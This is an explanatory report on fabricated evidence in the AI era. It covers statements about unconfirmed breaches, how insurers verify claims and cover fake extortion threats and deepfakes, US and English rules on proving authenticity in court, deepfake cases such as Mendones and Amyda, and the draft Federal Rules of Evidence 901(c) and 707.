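Even at 5%, the retailer doesn't know that nobody broke in. It can avoid most of the cost of a false alarm without claiming to know, by describing only what it has checked. For the hotel, suitable statements would depend on what it had found:

| What the hotel knows | Wording that stays true | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| It has received a claim | "Someone claims to have our guests' data. We are checking." | "This is a hoax." |
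| No sample row matches | "The sample does not match our records." | "We were not breached." |
| Its log search found nothing | "We searched 90 days of sign-in and database logs and found no sign of entry." | "There is no evidence of a breach." |
| Rows match, but the route is unknown | "Some of this data belongs to our guests. We do not yet know how it got out." | "Our systems are secure." |
| The agency has found the export | "Someone copied about 310,000 bookings from a travel agency that we use." | "This was not our breach." |

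Each statement should carry a date, because a later search may find new evidence. Before publishing a statement, the hotel can ask whether it would have to withdraw it if the extortionist released the rest of the data. "We were not breached" fails that test, but "The sample does not match our records" passes if staff also checked archives and closed accounts.

Accurate wording can still mislead. A reader who doesn't know Oracle's product names would take "no breach of Oracle Cloud" to mean that customers' data was safe. So the hotel should also tell guests whether their own details may be in the leak and what to do about it, such as watching for fake booking emails. Its private statements to regulators and business partners should match its public ones. If it gets something wrong, it should publish the correction where the original statement appeared and say which sentence was false.

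## How insurers verify claims and cover fabricated threats

A company that investigates a fabricated breach claim may expect its cyber insurer to pay for the investigation, but while some policies pay if the company suspects a breach, others require a real one. Insurers also receive fabricated evidence, because people claiming for a crashed car or a lost suitcase submit photographs, invoices and estimates that anyone can now fake.

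### From photograph to payment

Suppose a driver uploads photographs of a dented door and a £3,200 repair estimate through her insurer's app. According to the consulting firm Milliman's *Accidents that never happened*, claims systems built for phones make it easy to submit AI-made pictures of crashes, along with false police reports. Insurers' procedures vary, but a doubtful claim might go through five steps:

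| Step | What it can catch | What can go wrong for an honest driver |
|---|---|---|
| Intake: the app records the policy, date, place and her account of the crash | A policy bought after the crash, or an account that keeps changing | People who are shaken also give inconsistent accounts |
| Automated screening: software compares the claim with earlier ones and tests the images | A photo from another claim, an unusually high estimate, signs of AI editing | Detectors also flag genuine photos, and her phone may have edited hers automatically |
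| Request for original files | Metadata that contradicts her account | She kept only copies from a messaging app that removed the metadata |
| Inspection: an engineer examines the car | Damage that is missing, older than the crash or inconsistent with it | She waits for an appointment, or the garage has already repaired the door |
| Referral to investigators | Staged crashes, false identities, links between claimants | She waits much longer and faces questions that feel like an accusation |

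Inspection is the best test of whether the damage exists, because it doesn't rely on the claimant's pictures, which may be generated. If an inspection costs £150 and always exposes a false claim, it is worthwhile for the driver's £3,200 claim when the chance of fraud is above about 5%. For a £200 suitcase, the chance would have to be above 75%. An insurer will therefore decide most small claims from documents, which are the easiest part of a claim to fake. It can still make cheap checks, such as asking for a card statement or calling the shop.

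An inspection can't show that a crash was an accident. Aviva (2026) describes a deliberate collision that led to injury and car-hire claims worth £470,000. The case collapsed when video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene. Investigators also have to check who is claiming. Durkin (2026), who directs investigations for insurers at Woodgate & Clark, warns in *How AI is changing insurance fraud and the ways investigators catch it* that criminals now fabricate identities as well as evidence.

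A mistaken finding of fraud can harm an honest claimant far more than having to pay for the repair. When Aviva finds that a customer has exaggerated a genuine home claim, it rejects the entire claim. Which?'s *Insurance fraud tops £1bn* (2024) explains that an insurer can also add the person to the Insurance Fraud Register, which makes it harder to buy insurance later. Someone who really lost a laptop takes a serious risk by using AI to recreate the missing receipt.

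### What the fraud figures count

UK insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, according to figures from the Association of British Insurers (ABI) in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. Individual insurers publish their own totals. For Zurich, Simms (2026), in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*, covers the 12 months before November. The three figures differ in what they count:

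| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK insurers, 2025 | Detected fraudulent claims | 93,900 | £14,300 |
| Aviva, 2025, including Direct Line | "Suspect claims" | More than 18,400 | About £12,700 |
| Zurich, 12 months to autumn 2026 | Fraudulent casualty, motor and property claims | 4,359 | About £25,100 |

The industry total probably includes claims from both companies, so adding the rows would count those claims twice. Courts can have ruled on only a small share of these cases, and none of the figures measure how many honest claimants insurers delayed or wrongly suspected.

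The number of detected cases fell by 2.7% to 93,900 in 2025, while their value rose by 14%. The fall is too small to mean much because the ABI revises its counts after publication. The ABI first reported 84,000 cases for 2023, the figure Which? used, but its *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion* later gave 88,100. The same page gave 98,400 cases for 2024, but the 2.7% fall implies that the ABI has since revised that figure to about 96,500.

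None of these sources counts AI fakes separately. One might expect easily made fake receipts and medical notes to show up first in travel insurance, where detected cases rose by 85% to 4,500 and their average value fell from about £3,000 to £1,900. That fits a rise in small claims with fabricated papers, but closer checking of small claims would produce the same pattern. Aviva says that AI-made images and altered documents are becoming more common, particularly in motor claims, but gives no number. Exaggeration is still the most common type of fraud in the ABI's figures, with 26,900 cases, and a person can exaggerate a loss without faking any document.

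Surveys produce more dramatic numbers. Verisk, which sells fraud-detection tools to insurers, found that 99% of the insurers it surveyed had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents. An insurer that had seen only one such document would count toward that figure, so it doesn't show how common they are. Australian insurers say their defenses haven't kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026). They are well placed to know, but this is their opinion rather than a measurement.

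### When a cyber policy covers a false threat

Two recent cyber policies treat fabricated breach claims quite differently: Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026), a specimen wording for UK businesses, and CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025), for Australian ones.

| Question | Tokio Marine HCC | CFC |
|---|---|---|
| Does an extortion threat have to be credible? | Yes, but the policy doesn't define "credible" | The policy doesn't say so |
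| Does cover for forensic work require a real breach? | Yes, unless the work tests a credible extortion threat | No, an "actual or suspected" intrusion is enough |
| Does a ransom need the insurer's prior written consent? | Yes | Yes |
| Does other spending need consent first? | Generally yes | Not in the first 72 hours with approved firms, except for extortion response |
| Does the policy cover income lost because of a false report? | No, it requires an actual breach | Arguably, because a suspected breach counts |

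Tokio Marine HCC will pay a security firm to determine the "validity and severity" of an extortion threat, but only if the threat was credible. The word "credible" could cause trouble. The sensible reading is that the company should judge credibility from what it knew when it hired the firm, since there would be little point in paying for an investigation if only threats that turned out to be true counted.

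An insurer could argue that a fabricated breach falls outside the part of the definition covering threats to release private information "taken from an Insured", because nobody took anything. The policyholder might then rely on another part, which covers threats to damage its reputation by posting false or misleading comments on social media. CFC's extortion cover has a similar provision. It is unclear whether either provision applies to an invented customer database on a criminal forum.

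Other insurers also require their approval for ransom payments. Beazley's guide to its cyber policy lists ransoms paid with Beazley's prior written consent among the costs that may be covered. Zurich's *Cyber Security and Liability Policy* has an emergency provision for breach costs when a company can't reasonably get written consent first. A company should check before an attack whether its policy has such a provision, since extortionists' deadlines often fall at night or over a weekend.

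Even if an insurer consents to an extortion payment, it may not reimburse the full amount if the data is fake. Kennco's *Hauliers Appendices C and D* (2019), a policy wording for trucking companies, limits the extortion payment to the covered damages and legal costs that the company would have incurred by not paying. If a company pays £25,000 to suppress invented records, that limit might be close to zero, since there were no real customers to sue. The company would argue that the insurer agreed to the payment when neither of them knew the records were invented. A company with similar wording should ask its insurer to confirm in writing how much it will reimburse if the data proves false.

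### One fake dump, two policies

Suppose a distributor receives an extortion email with a sample of its supposed customer database. It pays a forensic firm £30,000 and lawyers £10,000 to establish that the data is invented. No newspaper reports the alleged breach. Under either policy, the distributor pays the first £10,000 itself.

CFC's wording covers both bills because the distributor suspected an intrusion. Tokio Marine HCC's breach section covers a forensic firm's investigation of "a Security Breach or Privacy Breach", which the distributor didn't have. The extortion section could cover the forensic bill instead if the threat was credible and the insurer agreed beforehand.

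The lawyers' bill is harder to place. Tokio Marine HCC's definition of legal fees includes advice on a "suspected" breach, but the clause that pays those fees requires an actual breach or an adverse media report. The distributor and the insurer could each quote a sentence in their favor. Leaving aside differences in local law, the likely payments are:

| What the distributor did | CFC pays | Tokio Marine HCC pays |
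|---|---|---|
| Got written consent before hiring anyone | £30,000 | £20,000 if the threat was credible, or £30,000 if the legal fees also count |
| Hired approved firms at once and told the insurer the next day | Probably £30,000 | Probably nothing |

CFC's entry in the second row includes "probably" because its 72-hour allowance excludes the cost of responding to an extortion demand, and CFC might argue that testing the sample was part of that response. Asking for consent by email before the forensic firm starts work would avoid the argument under both policies.

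Tokio Marine HCC counts a published report of a "potential" breach as an adverse media report if it threatens material damage to the company's reputation. Such a report would make the legal fees easier to recover, and the policy could also pay for public relations. The policy still wouldn't cover sales lost over a false story, because that cover requires a real breach.

### Deepfake cover

In December 2025, the cyber insurer Coalition (2025) added cover for responding to deepfakes in eight countries, including the US and the UK. It pays for a forensic firm's written report, legal work to have the deepfake taken down, and crisis communications. CyberScoop's *Organizations can now buy cyber insurance that covers deepfakes* quotes the definition, which requires AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio that falsely depicts an executive or employee, or "falsely frames the organization's products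 or services".

A fake recording of a chief executive admitting to a breach would fit that definition, but an invented customer table probably wouldn't, even if a language model wrote every row. So the distributor in the example would have to rely on the rest of its policy.

Demand for this cover may be small so far. Coalition told CyberScoop that 98% of its claims involved no advanced use of AI. A Coalition researcher expects deepfakes to become a more widespread problem, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*.

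Insurers haven't settled which kind of policy should cover deepfakes. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Deepfakes Put Insurers in Deep Water* lists five candidates, including cyber, general liability and directors' liability insurance. It also notes that the insurer Chubb has added deepfakes to its cover for social engineering fraud, in which criminals trick staff into sending money. The law firm Kennedys' *Deepfake deception* warns that deepfake losses may be covered only by narrower crime, fraud or media policies, or not at all.

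Neither the Tokio Marine HCC nor the CFC wording has a general exclusion for AI. CFC's definition of a cyber event expressly includes attacks that use AI. An insurer can add exclusions to an individual policy, so a buyer needs to read the attachments as well as the standard text.

### Who has to prove what

In English and US law, the policyholder generally has to prove a covered loss, and the insurer has to prove fraud or an exclusion. A policy can make the policyholder's task harder. One from Tokio Marine HCC requires "clear evidence" that the policyholder's own losses resulted directly from a covered event. That sounds stricter than "more likely than not", though the policy doesn't define the term. The policyholder must also submit a signed statement of the event's time, place and cause within 90 days.

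A real victim may struggle with this. In 2024, AT&T still didn't know whether its customers' data had come from its own systems or a supplier's. Tokio Marine HCC's wording would partly help such a company. Its definition of a privacy breach includes the theft of private information, so a strong match between the leaked data and the company's records might be enough without proof of how the data got out. For breach and extortion costs, it also counts a supplier's systems as the company's own if the two have a written contract. But a company whose logs have expired might still be unable to state when or how the theft happened.

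Proving fraud is hard for the insurer too. A company could fabricate a breach of its own systems and claim for it. It would gain little from coverage of investigation costs, which go to outside firms, but it could gain more from coverage of income lost after a suspected breach. The insurer might be able to show that the data is fake but not who made it, and a company that honestly reports somebody else's fake hasn't committed fraud. CFC can treat a claim as fraudulent only if the company knew it was false, and only after a final ruling or a written admission. Tokio Marine HCC's fraud clause doesn't require a ruling first, so the company may have to challenge the insurer's decision through mediation and then arbitration.

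An insurer can often avoid the question of fraud by saying that the claimant hasn't proved the loss. For example, it might tell a driver that her photographs don't prove the damage, without accusing her of faking them. This keeps her off the fraud register, but it also lets the insurer act on a suspicion it never has to justify.

Insurers can fairly argue that the claimant controls the evidence, that fakes cost almost nothing to make, and that honest customers pay for false claims through their premiums. The driver can reply that the insurer chose to settle claims from phone pictures and has forensic tools that she lacks. It seems reasonable to expect her to supply whatever an honest person could easily obtain, as long as the insurer tells her what it doubts. If she still has the dented car, the insurer should send an engineer to inspect it before rejecting her claim over a photograph.

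## Proving or challenging authenticity in court

If a dispute like the driver's reached a US federal court, the judge would probably admit her photographs on little more than her testimony that they show her car. The jury would then decide whether they were genuine. Getting an item admitted is much easier than persuading the jury that it is genuine.

### A low bar for admission

The party offering an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party contesting it is the opponent. Rule 901(a), as printed in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), requires the proponent to produce enough evidence "to support a finding" that the item is genuine. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Suppose the judge in the warehouse case thinks there is a 30% chance that the supervisor's threatening texts are real. The judge should still let the jury see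 them if a reasonable juror could believe the worker's testimony that she received them.

Rule 104 divides decisions about evidence between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge alone decides most questions of admissibility, such as whether an expert's method is reliable, and the party offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets the requirement. That standard comes from case law; the rule's text does not state it, according to papers from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. Rule 104(b) covers evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. For example, a text message attributed to a supervisor reveals nothing about his motives unless he sent it, so its authenticity falls under Rule 104(b) and the jury makes the final decision.

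The low standard protects people like the worker, who has her own testimony and an old phone but no forensic expert. It also lets a convincing fake reach the jury if someone will swear it is authentic. Draft Rule 901(c) would raise the standard for some suspected AI fakes.

Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient evidence, and one is often enough. The worker can testify that she received the texts, which makes her a "witness with knowledge". She can also point to distinctive characteristics, such as a reference to a complaint that only she and the supervisor knew about. A witness can identify the voice on a recording. For a log, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the proponent describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results.

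These methods date from a time when fakes were harder to make. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 dispute over a settlement, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. A federal court in Virginia held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Daniel Capra, the advisory committee's reporter, objected that voice clones can fool people who know the speaker. The testimony satisfied the current rule, but it was weak evidence against the kind of fake the defendant alleged.

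### Certificates and copies

Rule 902 lets a company authenticate routine records with a written certificate, which saves a lot of money compared with sending an IT manager to court for each one. The Federal Judicial Center's *Fed. R. Evid. 902* dates the two provisions for electronic evidence, Rules 902(13) and 902(14), to December 2017.

| Rule | What it covers | What the certificate must show | What could still be wrong |
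|---|---|---|---|
| 902(11) | Business records | The company made the record at about the time of the event, as a regular practice | The person who made the entry was mistaken or lying |
| 902(13) | Records that an electronic system generates | The system produces accurate results | Somebody changed the record afterwards |
| 902(14) | Copies of electronic data | The copy matches the source, usually because the hashes match | The source was already false when somebody copied it |

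The party offering the record must give the opponent reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the record and certificate. The certificate covers only authenticity, so the opponent can still object on other grounds, such as the hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court.

Some certificates fail because they don't show that the data is reliable. In 2025 a federal court in New York declined to admit all of the prosecution's spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance, because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. In 2023 a court in Mississippi refused to accept data on a UPS truck's movements based on certificates alone, because they did not address the system's accuracy.

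Both examples come from a 2026 *Texas Law Review* essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. It examined every federal opinion found in two legal databases that discussed authentication under that rule between January 2020 and April 2026. There were only 19, 12 of them in civil cases. Almost all concerned computers, phones, tracking devices or similar electronics. In 12 of the 19, the court found the evidence admissible or potentially so, and in the other seven it excluded the evidence or said that the trial court should have.

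The proponent relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the 19 cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another method. The essay infers that courts could manage without the rule in most cases, though it advises keeping it for now as a check on data from ordinary electronic systems. The sample can't show how often lawyers use the rule, because undisputed evidence seldom leads to a written opinion. For the same reason, seven out of 19 is not a failure rate for electronic records in general.

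The study found that some courts demanded proof of reliability before they would treat a record as authentic, because Rule 901(b)(9) refers to showing that a system "produces an accurate result". That is a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets for other evidence. A proponent may be able to avoid it by calling a witness with knowledge. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), an appeals court accepted testimony from a witness who had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail, although she didn't know how the device worked internally. A proponent with a weak certificate should therefore have a live witness ready.

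Under Rule 1003, a duplicate is admissible to the same extent as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair. Another rule treats any accurate printout of electronic data as an original, so an objection that a log is only a printout will probably fail. The opponent needs a specific reason to doubt the log itself.

### One server log from disclosure to verdict

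The accounting firm in the earlier example accused its former IT contractor of logging in on a Sunday in May and deleting 1,140 backup files. Suppose the firm sues him in federal court for $240,000, the cost of rebuilding the files.

**Disclosure.** The firm hands over a two-page PDF with the incriminating lines. The contractor asks for the complete log in its original format, from a week before those lines to a week after, along with the name of the person who exported it and access to the server. He also subpoenas the cloud provider that rents the server to the firm. If the firm wiped the server after it began to expect a lawsuit, he can ask the judge for a remedy. The harshest remedies, such as telling jurors that they may assume the lost data would have hurt the firm, require proof that the firm meant to deprive him of the data.

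The firm sends him a formal request to admit that the log is genuine. If he refuses without good reason and the firm later proves that it is, he may have to pay the cost of proving it. He denies that the log is genuine and records his reasons.

The firm serves two certificates. In the first, its IT manager certifies that the logging system is accurate. In the second, a technician certifies that a copy of the log has the same hash as the file on the server. The contractor objects that the technician made the copy in June, so the matching hash cannot show whether somebody changed the log in May.

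The provider's records, which come with their own certificate, show that the server was off when he supposedly logged in and that an administrator's account at the firm deleted the files on Monday.

The contractor's expert compares the two sets of records and submits a report by the court's deadline. If the report is late, the contractor could lose the chance to make the argument. The advisory committee's papers mention *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, a New York case in which the expert report challenging a video came too late. The court's 2023 order therefore gives little guidance on how a court would rule on such a challenge.

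Before trial, the contractor asks the judge to exclude the log. The IT manager responds under oath that the firm once had two servers with similar names and that the provider's record must describe the other one. The judge finds this hard to believe but admits the log because a reasonable juror could accept the explanation. The firm then asks the judge to stop the contractor from calling the log fake. The judge bars general remarks about how easily people can edit logs, but lets him argue that someone falsified this one because the provider's record supports that claim.

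**Trial and verdict.** On cross-examination, the IT manager concedes that the firm's May invoice from the provider lists only one server. The expert explains why a time-zone error can't account for the conflict between the two records. The firm still has the burden of persuasion, so the jurors must decide whether it has shown that the contractor probably deleted the files. They find that it hasn't, and they don't have to decide who wrote the false entries.

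The result depended on the provider's record. If that record had expired, the contractor would have had only his denial against the firm's consistent log, two valid certificates and sworn witness. He could easily have lost, even though every rule had worked as intended.

### When "it could be fake" is not enough

Courts have mostly rejected challenges that rest only on the existence of deepfakes. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video. The defendant's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording.

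The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026, according to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* by the technology lawyer Brown (2026). The court held that the woman's detailed testimony was sufficient, and that speculation about AI did not raise a genuine question under Iowa's rule on copies. A party that fails to keep a video out of evidence may still be able to dispute its authenticity before the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules notes that the defendant in this case was able to tell the jury that the video was fake.

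New York's highest court reached the opposite result in February, by four votes to three. Three videos appeared to show a man sexually abusing his partner's 14-year-old daughter. The FBI had found them on the computer of a suspect who said he had hacked the family's security camera. Police officers matched the living room, and the mother identified the two people from screenshots. Chief Judge Wilson (2026) held in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* that this was not enough to authenticate the videos. The suspect did not testify and had kept only excerpts, and more than two years had passed before the FBI found them. An FBI agent testified that he had noticed no tampering, but nobody had asked whether he had looked for it or knew how to.

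Wilson added that deepfakes had made matching the details of a room "a more suspect form of authentication", because fabricated videos often reuse real places and people. The dissenting judges replied that nobody had mentioned deepfakes at the original hearing, and they feared that any party could now block a video by raising the possibility of a deepfake. Capra also reads the decision as making the proponent disprove fabrication without any initial showing from the opponent.

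That reading seems too strong. Wilson relied mainly on a 1999 case in which the same court had rejected a grocery store's surveillance tape, long before deepfakes, and wrote that the likelihood of alteration was "beside the point". The facts also differ from *Amyda*, where the woman in the video testified and identified her own body and room. In the New York case, neither person in the videos testified, and the girl had denied any abuse in an interview. Still, the two courts disagree about how much weight to give a matching room, and a party with a video of uncertain origin should find out which view its court takes.

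Judges can also limit what lawyers suggest to a jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. The defense had offered it "without any effort to identify a connection to Peterson's case". In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal trial court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after a defense lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

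Neither ruling prevents a challenge based on evidence about the particular item. Some judges also do not screen such arguments closely. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a California federal court refused to let a defendant inspect the government's wiretap equipment for signs of AI fabrication, but said he could make his arguments to the jury.

Pointing to a specific defect may get a challenge heard, but the challenge won't necessarily succeed. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino claimed that somebody had inserted words he never said into footage of his encounter with its security staff. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the footage. To answer this claim, which had taken him little effort to make, the police department submitted a declaration from its systems administrator, and the casino's owner submitted a forensic analyst's report. The judge watched the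 footage privately, found no sign of alteration and rejected the claim.

Judges differ on how much the opponent of an item must show before they will investigate its authenticity. In the advisory committee's survey of federal judges, 17 who had possibly faced a deepfake challenge answered a question about this, and eight of them had required an initial showing. Among judges who had never faced such a challenge, 82% said they would require one. When asked what that showing should be, 42% of those who answered described minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% wanted only a reasoned argument, and 3% would insist on an expert. These are answers to a hypothetical question, but they suggest that an opponent who can't afford an expert should at least submit a sworn statement identifying what is wrong with the item.

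### *Mendones* and the choice of sanction

A court that finds a party fabricated evidence can do much more than exclude it. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, the California housing case described earlier, the plaintiffs represented themselves and submitted the suspect exhibits in March 2025 to try to win without a trial. Judge Kolakowski noticed the problems herself. In two videos, a witness called Geri Haas spoke in a monotone, her face barely moved, her mouth didn't match her words, and the footage looped. A third video appeared to show the real Haas, whose accent, gestures and expressions were quite different.

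Other exhibits had simpler faults. In pictures supposedly from a doorbell camera, a man appeared in color against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs said one chat came from Instagram and another from Zoom, but both images had the same menu bar. At a hearing in June, one plaintiff said some witnesses had died or that she couldn't contact them. The judge then ordered both plaintiffs to answer questions under oath.

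The metadata was less decisive than the coverage of the case suggests. The judge cited the age of the iPhone it listed when she rejected the claim that Haas had supplied an AI-made video. But people can make such videos with other companies' software, so the phone's age doesn't rule out the claim. Berman reports that the judge also suspected somebody had added to the metadata, which included a copyright notice of a kind not normally found there. If so, the phone model might be false too. The comparison with the genuine video of Haas was much stronger evidence.

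The judge thought a fine inadequate because the plaintiffs had gone beyond citing fictitious cases, the more common misuse of AI in court. She said excluding the proven fakes would be "effectively toothless", since others might escape notice. She called a referral for criminal prosecution both too severe and "not sufficiently remedial". She instead imposed a terminating sanction, which ended the case and barred the plaintiffs from bringing it again. They had contested her provisional ruling but did not appear at the hearing on 9 September, according to eDiscovery Today.

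Dismissal makes sense when a court can no longer trust anything a party submits, but a mistaken finding of fabrication would end an honest person's case. In *Rossbach*, the court found fabrication by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not," before it dismissed the suit. The accounting firm's contractor might struggle to meet that standard. He can prove that the log is false, but a rogue employee could have written the entries without the owners' knowledge. He would need to show who used the administrator's account on Monday and what the firm knew when it filed the log.

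The judge in *Mendones* caught the fakes, but that is a poor guide to how courts will handle better ones. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana, quoted in Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, pointed out that the *Mendones* fakes were crude enough for her to spot. He also doubted that a proposal, now draft Rule 707, to apply expert-evidence standards to AI-generated material would have prevented the problem, because the plaintiffs had no lawyer.

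### An indictment before anyone tested the evidence

Fabricated evidence can do harm before a judge considers Rule 901. In *United States v. Hernandez*, a Texas case, an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led a grand jury to indict an innocent person. The authentication rules don't apply to grand juries, which decide whether to bring serious federal charges. The government later asked the court to dismiss the charges and gave no explanation. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court only at the sentencing hearing in January 2026.

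A judge mentioned this case in response to the survey question about deepfakes, but the committee's papers do not say that AI made the recordings. Someone could have staged or edited them by ordinary means. The case is still good evidence that false recordings can lead to criminal charges. It also shows why such incidents are easy to miss. The innocent person's court file contains no ruling on authenticity, so a search of published opinions would not have found the case.

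Prosecutors could reduce this risk by testing an informant's recordings before seeking an indictment. They can ask for the original device and compare the recordings with phone records or other evidence that the informant doesn't control. A defendant who waits for trial to raise the issue may already have spent months in jail or lost a job.

### England and arbitration

In English civil courts, a party that receives a document through disclosure is treated as admitting its authenticity unless the party serves a notice requiring proof at trial. Civil Procedure Rule 32.19 sets the deadline for that notice as the last date for serving witness statements or seven days after disclosure, whichever is later. If the contractor's case were in London and his lawyers missed the deadline, he would need the court's permission to contest the log's authenticity.

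Most English civil trials have no jury. The judge who admits a document usually also decides whether it is genuine, so the parties argue more about its weight than its admission. English courts can dismiss a case over forgery too. In *Arrow Nominees v. Blackledge* (2000), the Court of Appeal ended a shareholder dispute because forged documents had put a fair trial at risk.

Arbitrators, whom the parties appoint to decide a dispute privately, have even more freedom. Many follow the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, under which the tribunal decides what to admit and how much weight to give it. The tribunal can demand to see an original. If a party withholds a document without a good explanation, the tribunal can infer that the document would have hurt that party's case.

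The tribunal has limited power over outsiders, so it may need a court's help to obtain records from a company that never agreed to the arbitration, such as the cloud provider. The contractor should therefore ask the provider to preserve its records as soon as the dispute begins. Courts review arbitration awards on narrow grounds, so a record found after the award may come too late to help him.

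## Proposals to change who must prove authenticity

A US judge who thinks an item is probably fake must usually still admit it if a reasonable juror could find it genuine. Draft Rule 901(c) would change that for items that AI may have fabricated. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied AI evidence since 2023 but has not decided whether courts need a new rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the draft's wording as of May. Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee.

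### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

1. The opponent must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part.
2. If the opponent does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

The first step sets the same low standard for the opponent that the proponent meets today. The second raises the proponent's standard and makes the judge, not the jury, the first to decide whether the item is genuine. If the judge in the warehouse case again puts the chance that the texts are real at 30%, the result would depend on what the supervisor offers:

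| What the supervisor offers | Under today's rule | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| An argument that anyone can fake a text | Admitted | Admitted |
| Evidence that AI fabricated these texts | Admitted | Excluded |
| Evidence that the worker made them without AI | Admitted | Admitted |

If the judge put the chance at 60%, the texts would go to the jury in every case, and the supervisor could still tell the jury they were fake. Furman compared this with a disputed confession. The judge first decides whether police coerced it, but a defendant who loses that argument can repeat it to the jury.

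The opponent would normally have to give notice of the challenge before trial. The draft also covers records that a party authenticates by certificate, so the accounting firm's two certificates would not have protected its server log from such a challenge.

According to a note attached to the draft, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because the witness may honestly mistake a fake for the real thing. That is a good reason to distrust someone who merely recognizes a voice. It applies less to the warehouse worker, who knows whether she received the texts, so the question is whether she is lying, which juries normally decide.

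### How much evidence would trigger the inquiry

The draft's effect depends heavily on how much the opponent must show at the first step. At the May meeting, Furman suggested that this showing might be fairly easy to make, and that a defendant could submit a sworn statement that he was not the person in a video. Daniel Capra, who drafts the committee's rules, replied that a judge would have to find the statement sufficient, and that simply claiming "deepfake" would not be enough.

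If a sworn denial is enough to challenge evidence, anyone willing to risk perjury can make the other side prove to the judge that the evidence is authentic. If it is not enough, the challenger needs something more technical. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could supply that if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but said there could be other signs, such as the device an item came from or how it fits among genuine items.

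The supervisor would need access to the worker's phone to find such signs. The draft would therefore work better against fakes with visible flaws than against the most convincing ones, which might never reach the second step. OpenAI's warning in October that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes strengthens Shapiro's objection.

### A fake customer table

Suppose a man sues a retailer for leaking his data and offers a table of 5,000 supposed customers that he found on a criminal forum. The retailer looks up every row and finds no match. That is strong evidence that the table did not come from its database, but it does not show how anyone made the table. Under the draft, the method matters:

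| How someone made the table | Would the draft apply? |
|---|---|
| A language model wrote the rows | Yes |
| A program learned the patterns in a real table and imitated them | Probably |
| A simple script picked names and towns from lists | Probably not |
| Someone relabeled records from another company's leak | No |
| Someone typed the rows by hand | No |

The second and third rows depend on the draft's definition of generative AI as a system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. A simple statistical program could meet that definition, but a script that fills each column at random does not obviously imitate any data. Where the draft doesn't apply, the man only has to meet the current, lower standard.

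Europcar's dispute with Hunt over whether ChatGPT had produced the fake customer records would therefore have mattered in court, even though it had no bearing on whether the customers existed. A retailer in that position would have to pay to investigate the forger's tools after already showing that the data wasn't its own.

Furman asked whether the rule should cover every kind of fake, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra objected that this would disturb settled law, for instance on social media posts, and that fakes made without AI are much easier to detect. He is right about data faked with simple scripts, as the Europcar sample showed. But relabeled records are harder to detect, because they belong to real people and can pass every test on the rows themselves.

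The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules chose the word "generative" partly because of a report by the law professor Rebecca Delfino, which it quotes in its May papers. Delfino warned that a rule on "artificial intelligence" could also cover automatic transcripts and security footage that software had merely sharpened. Her concern is sensible, but a rule on fabrication by any method would also exclude honestly sharpened footage. That scope seems better, although it would require more hearings.

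### Two proposals that are easy to confuse with it

Draft Rule 707 concerns output that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's result on whether two faces match. The concern is that the output may be wrong, not that somebody faked it. A human expert must already show that an opinion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by offering AI output through a witness who ran the program but knows nothing about how it works.

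The draft would apply the same test to the output. The May version ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system, though in "exceptional circumstances" a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

An AI detector's score would probably count as output of this kind. To show jurors that a detector had rated the worker's screenshots 0.9, the warehouse company would normally need an expert. The judge would ask whether anyone had validated the tool in similar circumstances. That is the right question because detectors do badly on some documents.

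The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Furman reports that three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought its original term, "machine-generated", was too broad. The committee replaced the term and agreed that the revised rule would need a second round of comments, but postponed that round.

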